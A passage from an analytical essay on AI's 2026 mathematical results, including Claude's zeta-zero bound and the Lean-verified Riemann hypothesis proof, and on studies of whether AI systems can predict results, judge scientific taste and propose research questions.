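once n is large enough. To disprove this, someone has to find a fixed positive δ and arrangements of as many points as one likes with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs.

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved a well-known problem. Erdős chose the problem, so the result gets the lowest grade, F-0, for choice of question. The solution goes further than AlphaGo's move 37, because AlphaGo picked from a few hundred legal moves, while a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture could be any arrangement of points.

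The writer Erik Hoel pointed out that an existing model reproduced the result. Better prompting may therefore explain part of the apparent gain from the new model. Separating the two effects would require giving both models the same instructions, tools and amount of computing. For example, if the new model succeeds in 20% of its runs and the old one in none, but the old one reaches 15% with the new model's prompt, then three-quarters of the apparent gain came from the prompt.

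A reproduction needs its own controls. Anyone who attempts one after the announcement knows that the conjecture is false, and a prompt that asks for a counterexample gives the model a hint that mathematicians lacked for eighty years, which keeps it from searching for a proof that doesn't exist.

If Hoel is right, machines were able to do this kind of mathematics before anyone noticed. That would make the progress of early 2026 less sudden, but it wouldn't lower the level machines had reached. People would also still have a role in discovering how to get the best work out of a system they already have.

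### Claude's bound on the zeta zeros

Around August, OpenAI released ten more results together, with Lean certificates. As noze puts it, publishing results this way moves trust from the producer to the checker. Anthropic's main result that month is more informative about how a machine works, because the company described the process in some detail.

The result concerns the zeta function, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann used to study prime numbers in 1859. It starts from the sum

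ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at the negative even integers, which are of little interest, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis states that all these other zeros have real part 1/2, so that they lie on one vertical line. Before August, mathematicians could prove that at least 41.6% of them do. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised the figure to 67.2%.

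Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself while he sent little more than messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Two copies developed the key ideas, with suggestions from 13 others. Another 30 tried and failed to find new ideas, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

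The new bound combines research by four mathematicians on the spacing of the zeros with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Claude built a quadratic form, a kind of function that one can summarise by a list of positive and negative numbers. Zeros on the line contribute to the positive side, and zeros off it to the negative side. It then used an inequality that limits how short such a list can be, given only its sum and the sum of its squares. In the simplest inequality of this type, the number p of positive entries satisfies

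p ≥ (sum of entries)² / (sum of squares),

as long as the sum of entries is positive. For the list 3, 3, 2, 2, −1, the sum is 9 and the squares add up to 27, so there must be at least 81/27 = 3 positive entries. There are in fact four, but the inequality guarantees three without anyone looking at the entries one by one. In the same way, Claude could show that many zeros lie on the line without locating them.

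This resembles the experiments in which a model combined facts from two experts to answer questions that no single expert could. The necessary ideas had already been published, and nobody had combined them. But combining them also required a new step that specialists in a famous field had missed.

The result went through several checks. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and the company thanked two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, for examining the paper at short notice. Claude also worked with another employee on a Lean version of the proof. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author and credits Sumner with posing the problem. Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for communicating the result.

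The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models write. Even at 50 dollars per million, that output would have cost only about 1,550 dollars, not counting the cost of what the copies read.

The same Claude model had just failed, so its success after some encouragement further supports Hoel's argument about prompting. But the second session also went much deeper than the first, so nobody can tell how much the encouragement contributed. According to Anthropic, a prompt with similar encouragement had helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. If such messages matter, the person sending them doesn't need to know any number theory.

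Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described the problem as no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for solving each.

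In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that some related fluid equations can break down when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The same day, OpenAI claimed that a group of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself, in a version that allows such a force. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled.

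Buckmaster then alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

The older contributions matter more than this quarrel for judging what machines can do. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing flows that break down under an outside force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster started from their work. No language model had proposed this programme of research. The Clay Mathematics Institute noted that recent breakthroughs in the field had already raised hopes of a solution. A machine that finishes such a programme has done something that no person managed, but it has followed a direction that people found.

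People have also not verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as the later Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that they say is stronger than OpenAI's. Most people missed it because Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on the same day.

### A strip before a line

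In early October OpenAI released a very large batch of results. Understanding AI counts 706 significant ones and reports that mathematicians now call the release "The Drop". Neal McBurnett ran Lean on all the formal proofs in the batch and found them internally consistent, though he writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that he understood none of them.

One result in this period concerned the zeta function. Call a number θ a boundary if no zero has a real part greater than θ. The Riemann hypothesis puts the boundary at 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the claim that some fixed boundary below 1 exists, which mathematicians had never proved. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that an OpenAI manuscript of 30 September claims a boundary of 7/8, and a second, dated 5 October, claims the weaker 11/12.

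The boundary controls how regularly the primes are spread. Count each prime p, and each power of p, with the weight log p, and let ψ(x) be the total up to x. This total is always close to x, and a boundary at θ guarantees that

|ψ(x) − x| ≤ C x^θ (log x)²

for some constant C. The table gives x^θ, the main part of the possible error, for x = 10^24.

| Result | Boundary | Main part of the error |
|---|---|---|
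| OpenAI manuscript of 5 October | 11/12 | 10^22 |
| OpenAI manuscript of 30 September | 7/8 | 10^21 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1/2 | 10^12 |

The step from 11/12 to 7/8 cuts the error by a factor of ten, and the step from 7/8 to 1/2 cuts it by a factor of a billion.

People contributed to the quasi-Riemann work, which drew on techniques that the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed. A person also edited the second manuscript to make it readable. Dunn said on 22 October that he believed this manuscript was correct but that it was too early to tell whether it would help with the full hypothesis. Alpöge announced his proof 29 days later.

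### Steering and being outpaced

Alpöge published a four-page letter and a very large collection of Lean files, but no paper. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter at length. The letter's timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had just announced, so a rival company's AI may have supplied part of the starting material. By 15 November, Alpöge and Claude had found the decisive combination of ideas, and a day later they had a proof of a more general hypothesis.

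The argument descends from one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers, where the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many points lie on certain curves. He constructed a function that equals zero at all of these points, and does so with high multiplicity, as (x − 2)³ does with multiplicity 3 at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it vanishes m times at each of N points, then

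N ≤ D / m.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can therefore have at most 20 points where it vanishes 50 times, and the limit falls as the required number of times increases.

Mathematicians show that a function has high multiplicity at a point by differentiating it repeatedly. This doesn't work for whole numbers, which have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for the original hypothesis. Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation. There he and Claude examined chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, where each lift is the analogue of one unit of multiplicity.

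For the weighted count of primes up to X, Claude then proposed a chain of √X lifts, which is a trillion when X = 10^24. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and he reports tens of similar moments. He describes his own part as steering, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote he says that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

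Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, concluded that Alpöge had played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes him comparing Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison seems fair, but it rests on Alpöge's own account. Alpöge has a professional reason to claim credit for himself and a commercial reason to give it to Claude. His employer went public that same week, though he denies that the timing was cynical.

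Nobody has given the same model the same problem without Alpöge, which would help show how much he contributed. The closest comparison is Sumner's attempt in August, when Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis without expert guidance and failed. But Alpöge had three more months of published results to draw on, and he may have used a better model. The comparison therefore can't show whether his guidance was essential or only saved Claude a few weeks.

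A person may have found a proof without any machine. On the same day, mathematicians announced a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it alone for almost twelve years. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If the draft holds up, the Riemann hypothesis was within one person's reach, and the machine's advantage was mostly speed, since it took six weeks rather than almost twelve years.

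### What the checkers certified

The Lean files contain about 17 million lines, probably more than people have written in Lean since the language began. On 21 November, a day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct. In a joint statement, they expressed "full confidence" in the result (quoted in Mint, 2026).

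An independent reviewer named Sutherland also checked the proof, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report. One of his checkers accepted it in just over three minutes and another took under 28. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Together the checks covered the known ways a Lean proof can mislead.

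| Possible fault | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| The code states a different theorem | Two independent tools matched its statement to the one in Mathlib |
| The code adds an assumption or skips a step | Sutherland confirmed that it uses only the three standard axioms |
| A proof checker has a bug | Several checkers, written in different languages, accepted the proof |
| The files contain code that interferes with the check | The checkers worked from an inert copy of the proof |

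The first row depends on whether Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, and Alpöge had no influence on that statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that added it to the library well before anyone had a proof to fit it to. Two of the checkers in the third row also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Those proofs or the hardware could in principle be wrong too, but few long proofs written by people have been checked as carefully.

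The official certificate covers only the original hypothesis. The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions, which describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Alpöge says his method proves it too. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), his argument covers Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland confirmed that the files prove five target statements, some of which concern the generalised hypothesis, so the generalised result has good support but not yet the same formal endorsement. Alpöge expects a still broader version, the extended hypothesis, to follow with more time.

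The prize will take longer because the rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute therefore cannot award it before the end of 2028. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules predate modern AI, and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the money. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the announcement as a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends the slow process. The institute holds that acceptance depends on understanding as well as correctness.

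### Whether anyone understands the proof

By early December nobody understood the argument. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge intends to understand the argument and write it up. He had jokingly given a figure of 250,000 pages, which newspapers reported as the length of an existing write-up, and he later apologised for the confusion. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* also quotes him calling the code "full of garbage". He expects much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

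Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. James Maynard of the University of Oxford had been 98 or 99 percent certain of the proof before the certificate. He was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing" from what was apparently the same proof.

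HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews from before the announcement in which mathematicians said how they would react to this situation. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a Lean proof nobody can read would not count, for him, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought such a proof would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could study it one piece at a time.

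Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto drew a useful distinction between proofs that people may fail to understand because they are poorly explained and proofs that are too complicated to read in a lifetime. If a proof were poorly explained, many mathematicians would work to understand it, and AI could help. A proof too complicated to read would make them surer of something they already believed but change little else.

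Judged by length alone, Alpöge's files are uncomfortably close to the second kind. At ten seconds a line, a reader working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read them. But machine-written code is often far longer than the idea behind it. The quasi-Riemann result is somewhat encouraging, because human experts had worked through that proof within weeks. One of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Computers helped to prove it in 1976 by working through a huge number of cases, and Tao notes that mathematicians still lack a conceptually clear proof.

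Some critics go further and deny that a machine has proved anything. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition the Riemann hypothesis is still open. They are right that insight is a large part of what mathematicians want. But Alpöge and Claude have established that the hypothesis is true, which generations of gifted people had tried and failed to do, and calling that achievement something other than a proof doesn't put it within human reach. Their definition makes the situation stranger, since it implies that a machine can establish a truth for which people have no proof.

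The proof will test David Deutsch's view that people can understand any explanation. If mathematicians come to understand it over the next few years, with or without help from machines, that will support his view. It will also show how far understanding can lag behind discovery, which took Claude and Alpöge six weeks. This is the first famous case in which discovery has moved "faster than people can follow", at least for now and on one problem.

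### Failures that nobody reports

Companies announce the problems their systems solve but seldom list the failed attempts. A system with a 3% chance of solving any given open problem would solve about 30 out of 1,000. If its makers announced only those 30, it would seem to have mastered such problems, despite failing on about 970. OpenAI's hundreds of results in October are impressive at any success rate, but readers can't calculate that rate without the number of attempts.

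In its FrontierMath Erdős run, Epoch AI gave models 68 open problems and a fixed budget, and the best model solved two, or about 3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers. A system can therefore be almost perfect at research-level problems that people have solved and still fail at nearly all open problems.

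The budget makes the two figures hard to compare with the famous results. The Riemann proof took six weeks of work with an expert, and Claude's zeta bound came only in a second session, after 650 ideas had failed. More time or better prompting might have raised the score in Epoch AI's run, possibly by a lot.

A 3% success rate is not poor by human standards. People had left these problems unsolved, and a good mathematician who spent the same budget on each would probably solve none of them. But the low rate still weakens premise 5, because it suggests that success still depends heavily on the choice of problem. Machines have not surpassed people across mathematics as evenly as chess programs surpassed them at chess.

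Selection is a less convincing explanation of the Riemann proof. A company could pick from thousands of open problems the ones that happen to suit its machine, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test. Yudkowsky made this point after the announcement, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints. Forecasters had not thought it an easy target either. Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was for a solution in about 2035. In October, Tao had guessed 2050, and a group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

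Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that no machine can act appropriately in a really new situation, could still reply that the argument grew out of Stepanov's and that Claude had trained on the whole literature of number theory. Both points are true, but by that standard Alpöge could not handle a new situation either, since he learned from the same literature. He reports that Claude found steps an expert had not foreseen, in a problem with no worked solution to copy. The skill that machines first showed in games has therefore carried over to inventing long, unfamiliar arguments in mathematics, though a person had set the goal and a kernel could check the result.

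## Whether AI can pose the questions

People chose the famous problems that AI helped to settle in 2026. To foresee the questions of the most creative minds, AI would have to choose problems too. Three abilities are easy to confuse here:

- predicting which questions people will ask next
- proposing questions that experts consider good
- proposing fruitful questions that people would otherwise have reached much later or never

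A conference organiser who knows which scientists have just started working together might predict next year's questions quite well without having a good question of her own.

### Where scientists will look next

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, predicted one simple kind of discovery, the first report that a known material has a known property. They reasoned that scientists mostly connect things they have come across in their own work or heard about from colleagues.

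Their model takes random walks through the published research. Each walk starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that can be reversed), and moves to a random article that mentions it. It then moves to one of the article's authors or materials, then to another article involving that author or material, and so on. A step from one author to another represents a conversation between colleagues. The model ranks materials by how closely the walks connect them to the property. It uses almost none of the articles' text.

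Sourati and Evans gave the model only literature from before 2001. It picked 50 of about 100,000 compounds for each of three energy-related properties, and they compared its picks with what scientists reported up to 2018. On average it was right about twice as often as an earlier model that learned from the wording of abstracts. It also ranked scientists by how likely they were to find a new ferroelectric or thermoelectric material, and about 40% of the top 50 did so within a year.

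The model did especially well on COVID-19. Within 12 months, 38% of the treatments it picked had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% for the text-based method. One of them was the hormone progesterone. Almost no earlier papers mentioned it together with coronaviruses, but the walks repeatedly linked the two through research on immunity and on how diseases affect men and women differently. The doctors who started the trials gave similar reasons for testing it. Sourati and Evans counted a pick as correct if a trial began, whether or not the drug worked, so this result measures only how well the model predicted the questions people would ask.

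This is impressive, but the model predicts what scientists will try from what they and their colleagues have worked on, and it cannot assess whether the ideas are good. Information about authors doesn't fully explain its success, since a version without it still clearly beat the text-based method, perhaps because new discoveries tend to be close to old ones.

### Predicting results and citations

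BrainBench tests whether language models can predict the results of neuroscience studies. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), experts changed the findings in 200 journal abstracts from 2023, for example by turning an increase into a decrease. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract from each pair, so guessing would score 50%. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, and 66.2% on the topics they knew best, while the language models averaged 81.4%.

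The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated each abstract's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. For a text of t words (strictly, tokens) it is

exp(−(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_t) / t),

where p_i is the probability the model gives to word i after the words before it. If every word has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

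The models had probably not memorised the answers. A small model the researchers trained from scratch, without the test abstracts or any preprints, also beat the neuroscientists. Models did much worse when given only the sentences with the results, so they were also using the study's background and methods. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards do very well on BrainBench too. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model reasons about the brain as a neuroscientist would.

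BrainBench also does not test the hardest choice, because someone had already decided that each study was worth doing. A good predictor could still help with that choice, since an experiment whose result it predicts confidently will probably teach scientists less than one whose outcome is in doubt. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might avoid a study because a model predicts that it will fail, and so miss a breakthrough where the literature is wrong.

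Newer models can also predict which research other scientists will value. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one of which had significantly more citations than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. In the test, the model judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

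| Model | Correct on 1,000 test pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before this training | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B after this training | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with no special training | 81.6% |

The difference between the last two rows is 11 pairs, which could easily be chance. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers published after the period its training covered, so it wasn't just recalling citation counts. The training also partly carried over between fields. A model trained only on computer science papers improved by 6.5 percentage points in physics, compared with 16.8 for a model trained on all fields.

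Tong and colleagues compared their model with other language models on this test, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would beat an experienced scientist. The pairs also leave out close calls. The abstracts describe finished work, but a scientist choosing a problem doesn't have the results yet.

### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared human and AI research proposals. They paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each, on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their origin, and 79 experts scored them blind. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was small enough to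 be chance.

The experts probably submitted ordinary ideas rather than their best. Most came up with their idea after joining the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It ranked these and submitted the best. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so the scores were at best a rough guide to quality.

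In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of the human or AI ideas to carry out. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
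|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas but ended up behind. With only 43 projects, the final human lead could be chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is statistically significant on all four measures.

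The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, and they often gave it the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". The later reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed weak comparisons, high computing costs and poor experimental design, which few of the first reviewers had considered from the proposals alone.

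The AI system also proposed more work than anyone could do in three months. Six of its ideas required human ratings of the results, sometimes from native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic ratings instead. This substitution explains only a small part of the fall, since the pattern remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas.

Selection may have made things worse. The system picked its best-looking ideas from about 200, while each human expert submitted one. Suppose an idea's appeal on paper is its real quality plus a misleading part that varies just as much. Then, on average, half of the winning idea's apparent lead over the average idea is misleading, and human reviewers may be misled by the same features that raised it in the system's ranking. If so, the system may well have produced good ideas but had no reliable way to find them.

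Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar problem. They compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge given only the texts preferred the untested version in ten cases, and letting the judge look up related papers didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have been better, but nobody could know that from the text.

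These results weaken the case for AI-generated ideas based on Tong and colleagues' second experiment, in which they trained a model to propose follow-up ideas. The model wrote a group of ideas for each paper, the citation-trained judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat. After training, the model's ideas beat GPT-5.2's in 61% of comparisons but Gemini 3 Pro's in only 43%. Three language models made these comparisons from the text alone. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment stopped at the stage where AI ideas looked best in the earlier study.

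One of the proposals concerns whether reinforcement learning can give a language model abilities it didn't already have. The trained model suggested rewarding promising attempts that depart from the language model's usual reasoning. This is sensible, but Yue and colleagues had already named better exploration as a possible way to go beyond a model's existing abilities, and researchers in the field were about to ask the question anyway.

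### Hypotheses away from the crowd

A question that people would have missed has to be promising and remote from what they are working on. The information scientist Don Swanson found such questions in the 1980s by combining separate bodies of research. One set of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, with thick blood. Another reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Swanson was the first to connect these findings, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment. Experiments later supported the idea.

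Sourati and Evans automated this kind of search. For each material they estimated its plausibility P from the published literature, and its distance D from the scientists who study the property in question. In simplified form, the model's score is

(1 − |β|) P + β D.

A negative β favours materials that scientists will soon think of, and a positive β favours those they are likely to overlook. Suppose a familiar material has P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has P = 0.8 and D = 0.9. With β = 0.25, the familiar material scores 0.70 and the unfamiliar one about 0.83. With β = −0.25, their scores are 0.65 and about 0.38.

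Sourati and Evans call the overlooked hypotheses "alien". As β rose, scientists took longer to reach the model's suggestions, and they never reached many of them in the years the study covers. Sourati and Evans scored the quality of the suggestions using physical theory or data on how proteins interact. The best values of β were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. For many properties, suggestions in that range scored higher on average than published discoveries. Scientists apparently crowd into areas that have already yielded their best results.

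This is the best evidence here that a machine can find worthwhile questions that people would miss, but it has two limits. The scores come from calculations, not experiments, and promising proposals can disappoint, as the AI research ideas showed. People also fixed the form of the question in advance by supplying the list of properties, so the model filled in the materials but could not have proposed a property that wasn't on the list.

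A machine can also come across a good question without anyone recognising it. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* describes how the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby and his colleagues used AI to find a connection between two areas of topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. They turned the connection into a conjecture and tried to prove it, but it was false, and correcting it required an extra quantity. The AI had already picked out that quantity, but the team "had just ignored it as a bit of noise", Lackenby said. Foreseeing a question requires both picking out what matters and explaining why it matters. The system had no way to give that explanation, and the mathematicians, who could, nearly overlooked the quantity.

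### A model that stops before Einstein

A more ambitious test would be to train a model only on texts from before a great discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed relativity as the example. Success would be strong evidence that AI can foresee the questions of the most creative minds, because the model could not be repeating Einstein.

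Two of the studies above are small versions of this test. Sourati and Evans's model was trained only on literature from before 2001, and the small BrainBench model had not been trained on the studies whose results it predicted. Both did well, but people had chosen which properties and studies the models made predictions about. Arriving at relativity would require the model to question something that nearly every physicist took for granted.

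It matters which part of relativity the model produces. By 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity in nearly their final form. A model could reach the same equations by combining published results. Einstein went further by asking what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. A model that wrote down the equations without raising that question would have matched Lorentz. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, is a harder test because less of it was already in print.

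Later knowledge can get into such a test in several ways:

- A scanned book may carry the wrong date, or a later editor may have added a preface or footnotes.
- The instructions may give the answer away. Someone who asks the model whether time could pass at different rates for different observers has already done much of Einstein's work.
- The people running the test know what they are looking for. If a model makes 20 proposals in each of 1,000 runs, a physicist searching through all 20,000 may well find one that resembles relativity.

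To guard against the last problem, the model would have to rank its own proposals before anyone looked at them. Researchers could then check how many of the other top-ranked ideas were good. A system would have shown judgment if it ranked relativity first among ten proposals, but not if it ranked it at number 14,000.

Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1905 than companies use to train today's models, so a historical model would probably be much weaker in general. If it didn't find relativity, the reason might be a shortage of text rather than a lack of imagination.

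### Who asked about the enzyme

The problem of leaked knowledge also affects current discoveries. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026) that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to find a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), how independent the discovery was. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

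Both accounts could be true. Claude may have contributed something the group had missed, and the group may have led it to the right place. Dividing the credit would require knowing what the group shared and when. If the researchers described a puzzling feature of the system and asked for an explanation, they posed the question, and Claude's choice of problem gets the lowest grade, F-0. If they shared only data, and Claude noticed the puzzle and changed the direction of the research, it might deserve F-1. F-2 would require Claude to have chosen the system on its own.

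Dated records of the conversations would help, and so would repeating the work without the group's findings, but there still might be no clear answer. Over four years of research, scientists make many small judgments about what is odd and what is worth a second look, and they can pass these on in a few sentences. For example, a scientist who mentions that one gene always appears next to another has told her listener where to look, though she may not think of it as posing a question.

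The same difficulty arises with people. Scientists often get a question from a remark at a conference and later believe it was their own. Colleagues can at least ask a scientist whom she talked to and what she had read. But a language model's training data may contain millions of papers, and companies seldom let outsiders search it.

People can also give a machine too little credit. In Axios' *AI is changing math*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that Claude's work on the zeta function showed it could do "interesting mathematical research", not only solve problems that people feed it. Anthropic's staff had picked the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude instead produced a theorem about the share of zeros on the critical line. Finding a part of the problem where it could make progress took real skill. However, the question was not new, because mathematicians had been raising the proven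 share for decades.

### Where good questions come from

Some people doubt that AI will ever pose great questions, because human questions come from human lives. A doctor who cares about her patients wonders why one recovered when another died. An experimenter who handles her own equipment notices when something is slightly wrong. Both belong to a community of people who argue about what matters. A language model has no patients to care about, no hands, and no colleagues whose respect it wants. Hubert Dreyfus's argument about relevance, that things matter to us before we start to reason, supports this view.

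One can reply that a machine can learn which answers turned out to matter without caring about them itself. The history of science records many questions and what came of them, so a system could learn from it what fruitful questions have in common. Tong and colleagues' citation results show that this approach works to some extent.

The reply is most convincing about stakes. Caring gives people a reason to ask questions, but it also leads them to ask the same ones, because familiar topics are safer for a scientist's career. Sourati and Evans's results suggest that this crowding makes scientists overlook good hypotheses. A machine could avoid the crowd because it has no career to protect.

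Bodies seem to matter mainly because they give people contact with the world. Li and Chen traced how the ideas behind eight research projects changed. In every case, the decisive change came from a particular experimental result or paper and altered one part of the idea. In one project, the researchers wanted a program to describe tables of data in words after only a few hundred examples. Their first results showed that copying words from a table is easy to learn from so few examples, but writing fluent sentences isn't. They then asked how to combine copying with a model that already knew how to write. Before those results, nobody could have asked that question with the same confidence.

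A measurement likewise led Kamerlingh Onnes to his better question. Li and Chen looked at only eight projects, all in computing, and relied partly on researchers' accounts of their own thinking. But if they are right, a system that runs experiments and learns from the results could acquire the same kind of contact with the world without a human body. Li and Chen also compared 35 existing research agents and found that none keeps a full record of how its idea changed, what evidence changed it and why, which looks like a fault engineers can fix.

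The point about community is the hardest to answer. Tong and colleagues cite David Hume's view that a standard of taste comes from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as that kind of verdict. A model trained on citations learns what past scientists came to value. But the greatest questions change what scientists value, and they are rare. If one paper in 100,000 opens a new field, the 2.1 million papers Tong and colleagues started with include about 21 that do. A model could predict almost every other citation count correctly and learn next to nothing from those 21. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers go uncited for years.

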